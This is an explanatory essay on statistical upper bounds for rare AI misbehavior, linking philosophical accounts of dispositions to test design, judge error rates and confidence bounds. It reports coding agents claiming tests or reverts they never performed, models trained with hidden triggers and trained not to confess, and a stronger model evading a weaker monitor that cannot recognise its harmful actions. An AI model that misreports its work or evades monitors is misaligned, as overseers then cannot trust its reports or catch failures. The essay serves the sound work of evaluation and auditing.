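# Statistical guarantees about rare AI misbehavior, and what they can say about a model's dispositions

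## What a disposition is, and what a test measures instead

A statistical guarantee about an AI model is an upper limit on how often the model misbehaves, stated with a level of confidence. It applies to inputs from a source the tester has described, such as a collection of programming tasks or a script that composes questions at random. Developers, auditors and safety researchers use these guarantees because they cannot know whether a model would be honest or safe in every situation it might encounter. A language model (a program that produces text in reply to text) accepts more possible inputs than anyone could list. Most models also choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next.

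"Honest" and "safe" describe dispositions, which are standing tendencies to behave in a certain way, including in situations that never arise. A test instead produces a rate, which is how often a model behaved that way in the situations tested.

### An assistant that reports checks it never ran

Suppose a coding assistant edits a program and tells its user that it ran the tests and they passed, but the record of the session contains no test run. This is a good example for the whole subject because anyone can compare the claim with the record.

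This failure also occurs in practice. *AgentSWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that build other agents, describes a case in which the model GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the final version of its program produced the required output on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) classifies 86 incidents as unsupported claims of having taken an action or investigated a problem. In one of them, an agent repeatedly claimed to have reverted an unauthorized configuration change when it had not. Incident counts show that the behavior exists, but not how often it occurs, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without an incident.

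Estimating a rate requires a random sample. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew sessions at random from a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents, and compared 435 of the agents' reports with the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. That category is much broader than the invented check, because it includes every report that announced a finished job when part of it was undone.

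The same researchers also sorted 339 claims from a separate set of cases, in which a user objected and the agent then admitted the problem. Only 13 misstated whether or when an action occurred, or what it changed, while 235 overstated what the work had achieved. Multiplying the two figures would not give a reliable frequency for invented checks, because the 339 claims came from complaints, and users may well notice some kinds of false report more readily than others.

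### Fragile glasses that never break

To call a glass fragile is to say what would happen to it in an open-ended set of knocks and falls, most of which never take place. A glass that sits in a cupboard for fifty years and is then melted down was fragile throughout, though it never broke. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behavior seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has.

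*Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis, 1997) states the simple conditional analysis, which many philosophers had taken for granted. On this analysis, something *x* is disposed at time *t* to give response *r* to stimulus *s* if and only if, were *x* to undergo *s* at *t*, *x* would give *r*. The glass is fragile because it would break if something struck it. Likewise, the assistant is disposed to invent checks because it would claim to have run a test it had not run if a user asked for a tested change.

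Lewis thought the analysis was false, and credited the refutation to the philosopher C. B. Martin. In one example, a sorcerer who likes a certain fragile glass stands ready to make it unbreakable the instant anything strikes it. The glass is an exact duplicate of others from the same production line, so it is as fragile as they are, yet it would not break if struck. Lewis calls a disposition finkish when the stimulus that ought to reveal it makes it go away. A stimulus can also create the disposition it is supposed to reveal. Martin described a dead wire attached to a device that makes the wire live whenever a conductor touches it. The wire is dead while nothing touches it, even though current would flow if a conductor did.

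Lewis amended the analysis to say that a glass is fragile if it has some intrinsic property, presumably in its microstructure, that would combine with the blow to make it break, provided the glass kept that property for long enough. This handles the sorcerer but has more trouble with what philosophers call masks. For example, a glass in thick packing material keeps its microstructure when dropped, but doesn't break. Some philosophers reply that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck without its packing. Lewis leaned towards a similar answer, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it is hard to reconcile with his insistence that exact duplicates share their dispositions.

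For AI models the mask is the closer analogy, because a test does not normally alter the model's weights (the numbers set by training). If every test session displays a notice that a reviewer will compare the assistant's report with the log, an assistant might report accurately when the notice appears and claim checks it never ran when the notice is absent. It would have the tendency to invent checks even during the tests, but the tests would never reveal it. *On Dispositional Masks* adds that bubble wrap masks a glass's fragility even if nobody ever drops the glass, so what actually happens is not enough to tell whether a mask is present.

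A later proposal, from the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, is close to what testers do. On their account, an object is disposed to respond in a certain way if it would do so in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases. An ordinary glass therefore still counts as fragile even if a sorcerer or a packing crate would protect it in a few cases, because it would break in enough of the others. The account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another. But someone has to decide how much each case counts, and there are infinitely many possible cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes setting a non-arbitrary standard as a tremendous task. A tester avoids that task by choosing a weight for each case, and the result then holds only for those weights.

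### Planted behaviors, and why honesty has no answer key

To find out whether a test works, researchers need ground truth, which is the correct answer to a question about a model, known independently of the test. For a narrow behavior, they can manufacture it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, mention a model that earlier researchers had trained to give wrong answers if the user's name was Alice. Those researchers know the trigger (the feature of the input that switches the model from good behavior to bad) and the response, and they can ask the same question with and without the name.

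Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They trained copies of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, to each show one of 14 behaviors, among them flattery, opposition to AI regulation and a secret geopolitical loyalty. Some copies learned from 3,000 sample conversations that displayed the behavior, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The researchers then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 56 models in all. An automated investigator questions a model and names ten candidate behaviors, and a grader checks these against the one the researchers planted.

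The makers know what they trained each model to do, but they had to test whether the training worked. They ran each model through 50 scenarios and counted the responses that a second model scored at 5 or more out of 10 for the behavior. All 56 models showed their trained behavior more strongly than the original Llama did, but the strength of the behavior is still a measured rate, with the same uncertainty as any other measured rate.

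Honesty is harder to define as a disposition because the word doesn't specify a stimulus or a response. It covers many pairs of the two, including admitting ignorance, reporting a mistake and describing one's own work. Honesty also depends on what the speaker believes and intends, which Smith and colleagues show can quickly become unclear. In one item from an honesty benchmark, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide, and the user, as the President, asks whether the documents are safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, complete with stage directions about its posture. The benchmark's rules count this as a lie, but it reads more like fiction that the model thought it had been asked to write. In another experiment, the researchers told Gemini in its standing instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and it kept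 to that identity under ordinary questioning. Its statement was false, but it may not have been dishonest if the instructions had changed what Gemini believed.

Planting a behavior through training does not solve this problem. Training a model to give Alice wrong answers tells us what it does, but not whether it believes those answers are false or has come to treat them as right for Alice. Smith and colleagues accept that labels are usually clear when a model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive, but a set of examples limited to such cases omits any deception the model does not write out. They also allow that two accounts of a model's beliefs might predict its behavior equally well, with no further fact to decide between them. Good behavior is just as ambiguous. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) lists several possible sources for the same compliant answer,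 from a stable grasp of the relevant value to a habit tied to signs of an evaluation.

Training a model to have a broad disposition does not ensure that it has one, so the aim of the training cannot serve as the known answer when checking a test. *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale* (2026) illustrates this by reporting three failed attempts to instill dispositions. The researchers withheld a first draft after finding that its large gains were artifacts. Their cleanest later result scored 0.683, where 0.5 is chance, and fell to 0.516 on fresh data. The models were tiny by current standards, with at most 2.3 billion effective parameters, so these failures are weak evidence about larger models.

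The invented check falls between these cases. For any single report, we can usually tell from the log whether the check took place, without a theory of what the model believed. But nobody planted the behavior, so nobody knows in advance how often it occurs or what triggers it.

### The failure rate and the guarantee

The statistical substitute gives up the open-ended "would" and asks about one random process. It has three ingredients. The model M is a fixed system: these weights, these standing instructions, these tools, this setting for randomness. The test distribution P is the stated random process that produces the test inputs. The judge J is the person, program or model that labels each response as a failure or not, a failure being a response that shows the bad behavior named in the claim. The failure rate is then

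p = Pr[ J(x, y) = failure ], where x is a random input from P and y is M's response to x.

The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* sets up the problem in almost the same way, with a "catastrophe detector" in place of the judge.

The number p averages over both the inputs that come up and the responses the model happens to produce. An assistant with a rate of 1% could invent a check once in a hundred attempts at any task, or it could always invent one on a particular hundredth of the tasks and never on the rest. Likewise, if one user in a thousand is called Alice, the planted rule gives the model a failure rate of about 0.1%, even though the model fails every time the user is Alice.

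Nobody observes p directly. A guarantee is an upper bound on it that holds with a stated confidence under stated assumptions:

p ≤ ε, with confidence 1 − δ.

Here ε (epsilon) is the highest failure rate that the claim allows, and δ (delta) is the risk of getting a false bound from an unrepresentative sample. An assistant that invents a check on 2% of inputs will get through 100 independent random inputs without a failure about 13% of the time (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13), so even a careful tester can draw a sample that makes the assistant look more reliable than it is. Setting δ at 0.05 means using a procedure that would yield a false bound at most 5% of the time over many repetitions with fresh samples.

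δ accounts only for bad luck in the draw, so "95% confidence" does not mean a 95% chance that the assistant is honest, or that 95% of its reports are accurate. A tester who lowers δ from 5% to 1% is better protected against an unlucky draw, but not against a judge that overlooks invented checks or a P that contains only easy tasks.

An estimate is a best figure for the failure rate, given without such an upper bound. Yang and colleagues' figure of 37.24% is an estimate. Their counts would also support a guarantee. If the 435 reports are a random sample and the labels are right, the rate in the collection they came from is at most 42%, with 95% confidence. That bound would apply to coding agents' reports in the collection, not to one fixed model. An estimate may well be closer to the true rate than the bound is, but it comes with no limit on how far the true rate could exceed it. For very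 rare failures, researchers sometimes offer only an estimate. The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of events so rare that billions of samples might contain none. It hopes the estimates will be good enough to tell a deliberately harmful model from a benign one, but it doesn't claim a proven limit on their error.

### Never, rarely on the test, rarely in use

People often say that a model "does not" invent checks, which could mean any of three things: it never does so on any input it could receive, it rarely does so on P, or it rarely does so in use. A guarantee supports the second claim. The third concerns the deployment distribution Q, the random process that produces the inputs the model receives once people rely on it.

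If the assistant never fails, its failure rate is zero on every distribution. But a rate of exactly zero on P does not show that the assistant never fails, because it may still fail on inputs that P never produces. This is one reason no finite test can settle a disposition. Inferring a low rate on Q from a low rate on P also requires an argument about how the two are related. Suppose P consists of small repairs to projects whose tests finish in seconds, while users may bring projects whose tests take an hour. If the model has any tendency to skip slow tests, it would show up in the users' projects.

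Which of the three claims matters depends on the harm. The Alignment Research Center reserves "catastrophic" for behavior that must never occur in the real world, such as an engineering assistant suggesting something that would lead to a doomsday device. It proposes treating a red team (people who search for inputs that make a model misbehave) as a random process and estimating the probability that it will produce a catastrophic input. This makes the question precise and makes P more likely to include the bad cases. The result is still a probability over a stated distribution, and the organization acknowledges that the inputs a model receives in practice may be quite different.

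For a lesser harm like the invented check, a low rate may be good enough, depending on the volume of use. At one failure in 10,000 reports, an assistant that writes a million reports a day would still claim about 100 checks daily that never happened. The Alignment Research Center makes the same point about more serious failures, noting that a model usually spends far more time in use than in training. A constant failure probability can therefore be too low for anyone to notice a failure in training, yet high enough that one is likely eventually.

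## Wording the claim: the distribution, the failure and the judge

The claim "The coding assistant invents checks in at most 0.1% of cases" is too vague to test. It doesn't specify which tasks the assistant worked on, whether a case is one report or a whole session, or who decides that a check was invented. The tester should settle these points before running the test, because someone who has already seen the results can often find a wording that makes the results look better.

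### Where the test inputs come from

The obvious source of test inputs is requests that users have already sent. By sampling at random from last month's sessions, a tester can estimate how often the assistant would fail on last month's work, which is probably closer to next month's than anything the tester could make up. But ordinary traffic may contain few of the situations that matter most, and recorded conversations include replies written by older models.

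Testers can write scenarios for situations that seldom occur in real traffic. A tester worried about slow test suites, for example, can write fifty tasks that have them. These tasks are a fixed list, so in a claim about them alone, the only randomness is in the assistant's responses. A claim about tasks "like these" also assumes that the fifty represent some wider population. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) includes the same caveat about results on a set of exam questions.

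A second language model can write tasks by the thousand. The generator, its instructions and its randomness setting together define a random process, and the test measures how often the assistant fails on the tasks that process tends to produce. If the generator repeats itself, ten thousand tasks may include far fewer distinct ones. The tester also has to keep the exact version of the generator, because otherwise nobody can repeat the test once the developer has withdrawn that version.

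The Alignment Research Center's idea of treating a red team as a random process suits a different question, which is how likely a determined search is to succeed. The idea also applies to automated procedures that add noise to ordinary inputs or have another AI system rewrite them, since these turn random numbers into inputs and so define a distribution. Human red-teamers are harder to treat this way because they learn from each attempt what to try next, so their attempts are not independent. The independent unit is arguably the whole campaign, which few organizations could afford to repeat a hundred times.

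The most explicit option is to write the distribution as a program. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for this. The tester lays out possible scenarios as a graph, and the program takes a random route through it. In one example, the points of the graph are harmful questions, and links join questions with similar meanings. The program picks a question at random, moves to a linked one and then to a third, and asks the model all three in a single conversation. Anyone with the program can see what the distribution contains and draw fresh samples from it. Because the statistics depend on runs being independent and following the same distribution, *Lumos* requires that outside tools, including the judge, neither change nor carry anything over between runs.

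In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) built inputs by drawing each token (a word or fragment of a word) independently from a stated distribution, such as one over hexadecimal characters. They counted a failure when the model output one particular token, so they needed no judge. They could calculate the exact probability of any input, but the inputs didn't resemble what users write.

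A program also makes it easy to see how much the result depends on details. Chaudhary and colleagues showed the model Qwen2-VL scenes from a driving simulator and asked whether a right turn was possible, which it always was. From 200 scenes at noon in clear weather, they estimated with 95% confidence that the model answered correctly between 78% and 88% of the time. In heavy rain, the interval was 3% to 10%. A claim about "right turns" that left out the weather would tell a reader very little.

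The same experiment shows why the failure must be defined as carefully as the distribution. Chaudhary and colleagues describe the answers in the rain as unsafe, but their judge only checked whether the model said yes, so the test measured wrong answers, some of which may have been safe. In the example they print, the model advised against the turn because visibility was poor, which many people would call overcautious.

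The claim also needs a rule for borderline responses. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 responses to harmful requests and, after settling their disagreements, judged only 132 to be clearly safe or clearly harmful. The researchers had deliberately included many responses on which automatic judges disagreed, so the usual share of unclear cases is probably smaller. But if failures are rare, even a few unclear cases could outnumber the clear failures.

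### One response, one session or one user

Suppose each of the assistant's reports has probability p of containing an invented check, and a session contains k reports. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one in a session is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p at 1% and 20 reports in a session, this is about 18%. When p is very small, it is close to k × p.

But failures within a session are rarely independent. An assistant that has invented one check may repeat the story in later reports. Without assuming independence, a tester who finds a 1% failure rate per report, with 20 reports per session, can conclude only that the rate per session is between 1% and 20%. The rate is 1% if the assistant invents checks in every report of one session in a hundred and in no other session, and 20% if no session contains more than one failure. A tester who wants a claim about sessions should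 therefore count sessions, as Chaudhary and colleagues did when they counted a three-question conversation as safe only if the judge passed all three responses. Counting sessions also keeps the tester from treating 20 related reports as independent evidence.

The same problem arises on a larger scale across users. At one failure in 10,000 reports, a developer who reads 2,000 reports a year has about an 18% chance of seeing an invented check, if failures occur at random. But the same average could come from one developer in a thousand whose projects trigger a false report one time in ten, while everyone else sees none. An operator who has to respond to incidents may prefer to count the days with at least one failure. With a million responses a day and one failure per million, that would be about 63% of days, again assuming independence.

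### Chance in the query and chance in the response

The failure rate p depends on two kinds of chance, which query comes up and how the model responds to it. The elicitation probability e(x) isolates the second. It is the probability that a sampled response to a fixed query x is a failure, and p is the average of e(x) over the test distribution.

Many tests remove the second kind of chance by taking a single greedy response, in which the model chooses the most likely next token at every step. A task on which the assistant invents a check 10% of the time could then show no failures, because the greedy response may well be honest. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found that one model gave a harmful greedy response to only 1.6% of their queries, but gave at least one harmful response to 74.0% when they sampled each query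 10,000 times.

A prompt's verdict can also change over far fewer repeats. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts on each of four models 20 times, at four randomness settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts did not get the same verdict (refused, partly complied or complied) every time. Even at the setting that should remove randomness, 5% to 12% of prompts changed verdict, and for one model Larsen attributes at least 9 of the 81 changes to the judge alone.

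Sampling one response per query is still a sound way to measure p, provided the tester uses the same settings that users get. For a fixed number of responses, spreading them over as many fresh queries as possible gives the most precise estimate. But the tester can't learn from one response per query which queries are risky.

The claim should state the settings because they can change the result. In a privacy test, Chaudhary and colleagues took one response per prompt at the default settings and estimated that Qwen3 4B kept an email address private between 94% and 99% of the time. When they instead calculated the rate over all the responses the model could produce, weighted by their probability, the bounds averaged 52% to 76%.

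### False alarms

Whatever the unit, no judge is perfect. The judge's sensitivity, s, is the probability that it flags a true failure. Its specificity, c, is the probability that it passes a good response. A flag can be a true failure that the judge caught, which has probability p × s, or a good response that it flagged by mistake, which has probability (1 − p) × (1 − c). The observed rate of flags is therefore

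r = p × s + (1 − p) × (1 − c).

Suppose the true failure rate is 10⁻⁵, or one in 100,000, and the judge catches every failure and has a specificity of 99.9%. In ten million responses, the judge flags all of the roughly 100 failures, along with about 10,000 good responses. About 99% of the flags are therefore false, and the measured failure rate is about 100 times the true rate.

A specificity of 99.9% is optimistic for a language model acting as judge. In *SARSteer* (2025), people rechecked a judge's labels on 500 responses. The judge had correctly flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe responses (98.4% sensitivity), but had also flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones (86.3% specificity). All 43 were refusals that went on to discuss the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. With that judge, a model that never failed would appear to fail about 14% of the time.

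False alarms waste effort, but they don't invalidate a guarantee. If the judge catches every failure, the flag rate is at least p, so an upper bound on the flag rate is also an upper bound on p.

### Missed failures

A judge that misses failures is more dangerous, because the flag rate can then be lower than the failure rate. Suppose a judge raises no false alarms but catches only 58% of failures. If a tester shows that it flags at most 1% of responses, the failure rate could still be as high as 1.7%. A reported bound of 1% on the failure rate may therefore be false, and a larger sample won't correct it.

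The figure of 58% comes from a real comparison in *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), which reports the labels that two judges gave to the same 400 responses. The judges agreed on 90% of the responses, but the second judge passed 26 of the 62 that the first, Llama Guard, called unsafe. If Llama Guard was right about those 62, the second judge caught 58% of them and missed 42%. Overall agreement was still high because both judges passed most of the 400 responses.

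Published error rates can also mislead readers who assume the wrong denominator. *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and a false positive rate of 3.7% for its judge, both as shares of all 270 responses in a human check. The other figures from the check imply that about 195 responses were truly unsafe and about 75 were safe, so the judge missed about 13% of the unsafe responses and wrongly flagged about 13% of the safe ones.

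Sensitivity also varies with the kind of failure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are better at spotting explicit harms such as violence than unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance. A judge that detects violent content well may therefore be poor at detecting false work reports.

The Alignment Research Center considers the worst case, in which a weaker, trusted model judges a stronger one. If the weaker model catches harmful actions only occasionally, a deceptive model should still show a higher measured rate of them than a benign one. But if the weaker model cannot recognize certain harmful actions, and the stronger model knows which ones, the stronger model could take them often and still have a measured rate of zero.

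### Correcting for the judge

If the tester knows s and c, the formula for r can be turned around to recover the true rate:

p = (r + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They estimate s and c from responses that people have also labelled, and add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in those estimates as well as in r. In their simulations, with a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 70% and 200 human labels, the 95% interval contained the true value about 95% of the time.

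It works much less well when p is tiny, because the calculation subtracts one small number from another that is nearly equal. With a specificity of 99.9%, the judge flags 0.100% of responses from a perfect model and 0.101% from a model that fails once in 100,000. To tell these apart, the tester must know the specificity extremely precisely. Even a standard error of 10⁻⁵, which is as large as p itself, requires about ten million good responses with human labels, according to Lee and colleagues' variance formula. People who labelled ten million responses would find about 100 failures, and could estimate p without the judge and with a tenth of that error.

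Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) reach a similar limit in *Noisy but Valid*. They test whether a failure rate is below a chosen threshold, using a few human labels and many from a judge, and work out when this beats using the human labels alone. Their condition implies that, for very low failure rates, adding the judge's labels helps only if the judge's false alarm rate is below roughly the failure rate. At one failure in 100,000, that requires a specificity above about 99.999%. Their main illustration uses a much higher threshold, 25%, and they warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare.

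*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer method that estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels make plausible. A version that treats the judge's confident and unconfident labels separately cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative tested. This helps when human labels are scarce, but the improvement comes from accepting some bias, so the method is better suited to estimating the failure rate than to giving a guarantee about it.

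All of these corrections need error rates that hold for the model under test. Fiedler measured s + c − 1 with Mistral Large as the judge of biology answers from two models, and found 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. Since the correction divides by this number, a value of 0.09 magnifies any mistake in the error rates more than tenfold. When Fiedler corrected both models' results with shared error rates, one comparison favored the less accurate model with high confidence. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) also reports that safety judges validated on one model's responses do worse on another's.

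When failures are rare, a simpler way to remove false alarms is to have people recheck every response the judge flags. In the earlier example, they would read about 10,100 responses instead of ten million. If their verdicts are right, the only remaining errors are the failures the judge missed. The tester can allow for these by dividing the bound on confirmed failures by a lower bound on the judge's sensitivity. Measuring sensitivity requires known failures, which are scarce when the behavior is rare, so the tester may have to create some.

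### The assistant's claim in full

With hypothetical numbers, a complete claim about invented checks might read as follows.

The claim concerns one fixed version of the assistant, with its published instructions and tools and the randomness setting that users get. A published script picks a project at random from a list of 400, a third of which have test suites that take over ten minutes, and then picks one of its open issues as the task. One trial is one complete session. A session is a failure if any report in it states that tests ran or passed, but the log contains no completed run of those tests after the last edit to the code. "The tests should pass" does not count. A language model finds the statements, a program compares them with the log, and a person rechecks every session they flag. This procedure found no failures in 3,000 independent sessions. It caught 196 of 200 further sessions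 in which the testers had planted a failure. If the person's decisions are correct and real failures are at least as easy to catch as the planted ones, the assistant fails in at most 0.13% of sessions from this script, with 95% confidence.

The 0.13% combines two bounds, each with a 2.5% risk of being false. If the procedure caught a failure in 0.123% of sessions on average, it would catch none in 3,000 sessions only 2.5% of the time. Catching 196 of 200 planted failures supports a sensitivity of at least 94.9%. Dividing 0.123% by 94.9% gives 0.13%, and the chance that either bound is false is at most 5%. A skeptic could rerun the script, or plant subtler invented checks and see how many the procedure catches.

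## Counting failures in random tests

The 0.13% bound in the coding assistant's claim is calculated from 3,000 sessions in which nobody caught a failure. The same calculation shows how many tests a stricter claim would need.

### A run with no failures

Suppose that each test input is an independent draw from P, that the model fails with the same probability p on every draw, and that the judge misses nothing. The probability of n tests without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. This falls as p rises, so there is one value of p at which a clean run has probability exactly δ:

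(1 − p)^n = δ, which gives p = 1 − δ^(1/n).

If the true failure rate p is above 1 − δ^(1/n), the probability of no failures in n independent tests, (1 − p)^n, is below δ. A run with no failures therefore supports the bound p ≤ 1 − δ^(1/n) with confidence 1 − δ. For small p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−np), so the bound is approximately ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3.0, so the bound is about 3/n.

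The formula doesn't include the number of possible inputs. Three thousand clean sessions support a bound of 0.1% whether the script can produce ten thousand tasks or more tasks than anyone could ever run. Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% takes only 2.3 times as many tests, but lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many.

### One failure or more

Long tests often turn up a failure or two. The bound then comes from a method that the statisticians Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. After x failures in n tests, the upper bound is the p that solves

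Σ (k = 0 to x) C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k) = δ,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tests out of n. The left side is the probability of seeing x failures or fewer, and with x = 0 it reduces to (1 − p)^n. For rare failures, the 95% bound is about 4.7/n after one failure, 6.3/n after two and 17/n after ten. One failure in 3,000 sessions therefore supports a claim of at most 0.16%, although the observed rate is only 0.03%.

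*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to a single fixed prompt to bound its elicitation probability. It uses the two-sided version, which adds a lower bound and splits the risk of error equally between the two bounds. After n samples with no failures, the 95% confidence interval runs from zero to about 3.7/n. In the paper's example, a model gave no harmful responses at a randomness setting of 0.7, so the lower bound stayed at zero. At a setting of 1.0 it gave four, and the bounds rose sharply.

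A failure raises the bound, which may tempt a tester to keep going until it comes back down. Suppose a tester plans to run 2,995 tests, enough to certify a rate of 10⁻³ if the model never fails, but sees one failure and continues to 4,742, enough to certify the same rate with one failure. Each bound is valid for a test of fixed length, but using both gives the model two chances to pass. A model that fails at a rate of exactly 10⁻³ would pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The tester should therefore fix the stopping rule in advance or use a method designed for repeated looks at the data.

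A developer who repairs the model after a failure has to start the count again. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain that repairing a conventional program can introduce a new fault, with no limit on how much worse the program could become, so only another long run without failures can restore confidence. The same applies to a retrained language model, because the earlier clean sessions came from a model with different weights.

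### What a certified rate costs, and what it permits

The table gives the number of tests needed at 95% confidence. The last column applies each rate to a service that produces a billion responses a day, counting each response as one test.

| Failure rate to certify | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure | Failures a day the bound permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 2,995 | 4,742 | 1,000,000 |
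| 10⁻⁵ | about 300,000 | about 474,000 | 10,000 |
| 10⁻⁷ | about 30 million | about 47 million | 100 |
| 10⁻⁹ | about 3 billion | about 4.7 billion | 1 |

A developer who runs 300,000 tests without a failure has thus certified a failure rate of at most about 10⁻⁵, which still allows 10,000 failures a day. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day would take 3 billion responses without a failure, or three days of the service's entire traffic. That may be merely expensive for short answers, but if each test were a ten-minute coding session, running 3 billion of them a thousand at a time would take 57 years.

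Requiring zero failures also rejects many models whose true failure rate is below the limit. A model whose rate is a third of the limit has only a 37% chance of passing. To have a 95% chance, its rate must be about 58 times lower than the limit. A tester can reject fewer of these models by allowing some failures. With ten allowed, a model whose rate is 2.7 times lower than the limit passes 95% of the time, but certifying a rate below 10⁻³ then takes about 17,000 tests instead of 3,000.

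### Six wordings of one question

All these figures count independent trials. A tester can quickly get a large n by writing a few questions and having a language model reword each one many times, but those trials aren't independent, because a model that answers one wording badly is more likely to answer the others badly too.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) presents a test of whether further training has changed a model's tendencies, such as turning down resources that its task doesn't require. The test measures that tendency with 30 questions, called stems, each worded six ways. Every model answers all 180 prompts twice, giving 360 replies. Kaplan treats the stems, rather than the individual replies, as the independent units and computes confidence intervals by resampling whole stems.

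The design effect is the variance of a result divided by the variance it would have if every reply were independent. Dividing the number of replies by the design effect gives the effective sample size. In six comparisons of a retrained model with a reference version, Kaplan found design effects from 0.9 to 3.0. At 3.0, the 360 replies from each model gave about as much information as 120 independent ones.

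The design effect also rose steadily with the size of the change, from 0.9 for a model that had barely changed to 3.0 for one whose share of acceptable answers had dropped by 43 percentage points. So a model that seems unchanged may give little sign that its bad answers would come in clusters. A test with no failures can't show whether they would, because there are no failures to compare.

Suppose a model answered the 180 prompts once each without failing. If the tester counts 180 trials, the 95% bound is 1.7%. With a design effect of 3, the effective sample is 60 and the bound is 4.9%. With 30 trials, one per stem, the bound is 9.5%, and only this bound holds however closely the wordings are related. Counting one trial per stem, certifying a rate of 10⁻³ takes 3,000 different stems, or 18,000 replies if each stem has six wordings. The extra wordings make it more likely that the test will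 detect a bad stem, but they can't replace new stems.

Kaplan applies the same reasoning to an eight-question evaluation from an earlier study, in which models trained to write insecure code began to misbehave on unrelated subjects. The evaluation has only eight independent units, however many answers the researchers collect. Even if all eight questions produced no misbehavior, the bound for a wider population of questions would be 31%.

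The number of independent trials depends on the population that the claim describes. In the coding assistant's test, a script picked one of 400 projects at random for each of 3,000 sessions, so each project came up seven or eight times on average. The test has 3,000 independent trials for a claim about sessions from this script, but only 400 for a claim about software projects in general, and only if those projects are themselves a random sample. With 400 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no observed failures would rise from 0.1% to about 0.75%, before any allowance for failures that the judge missed.

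### Certified risk over a distribution of prompts

In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) use the Clopper–Pearson interval to certify how often prompts from a stated distribution put a model at risk. Their distributions combine ordinary requests with instructions meant to break down the model's defenses. The privacy task combines each of 50 requests for a person's email address with 200 sets of instructions, for a total of 10,000 prompts. They drew 300 of these at random.

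For each prompt, the BEAVER program explores the model's possible responses as a branching tree, always extending the most probable unfinished response by one token. It separately adds up the probabilities of the finished responses that break the rule and of those that keep it. The unexplored responses could break or keep the rule, so the program gives a range that is certain to contain the true probability of breaking it. The researchers call a prompt risky if this probability is above 10%. They therefore measure the share of prompts with an elicitation probability above 10%, which is different from the failure rate p.

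The 95% intervals for that share, in percent of prompts, were as follows.

| Model | Leaks an email address | Writes insecure code | Writes toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2–56.8 | 29.0–40.0 | 13.8–22.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5–58.1 | 27.1–37.9 | 25.8–36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2–59.7 | 34.4–45.8 | 83.0–90.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6–54.1 | 33.4–44.8 | 90.3–96.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5–56.1 | 45.9–57.4 | 89.5–95.6 |

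For toxic text, the intervals clearly separate the two Qwen3 models from the other three. For email addresses, all five intervals overlap, and Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that they cannot say any model leaks less than another. Gemma had the fewest risky prompts, with 145 of 300, and Qwen2.5 had the most, with 162. A ranking by those counts would mostly reflect chance. If the true shares were 48% and 54%, a tester would need about 1,200 independent prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But overlap is only a rough check, because two intervals can overlap slightly when the difference is real. Comparing the models prompt by prompt, as Kaplan does, is usually more sensitive.

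These certificates are mainly evidence of danger. If the range for a prompt includes the 10% threshold, the researchers leave the prompt open and count it as not risky. The lower end of each interval is therefore a valid lower bound on the true share of risky prompts, but the upper end may be too low. A guarantee of safety from the same data would require counting open prompts as risky. For email addresses, this would raise Qwen2.5's upper bound from 60% to about 76%, because it had 52 open prompts. Qwen3-4B had none, so its bound would stay the same.

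The 300 draws are independent trials for a claim about those 10,000 prompts. But they all build on the same 50 requests, so a claim about email requests in general would need a wider interval to account for clustering. BEAVER also requires access to the model's token probabilities, and the researchers capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens. A coding session runs to thousands of tokens, so anyone testing the assistant still has to sample.

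### Aircraft software and driverless cars

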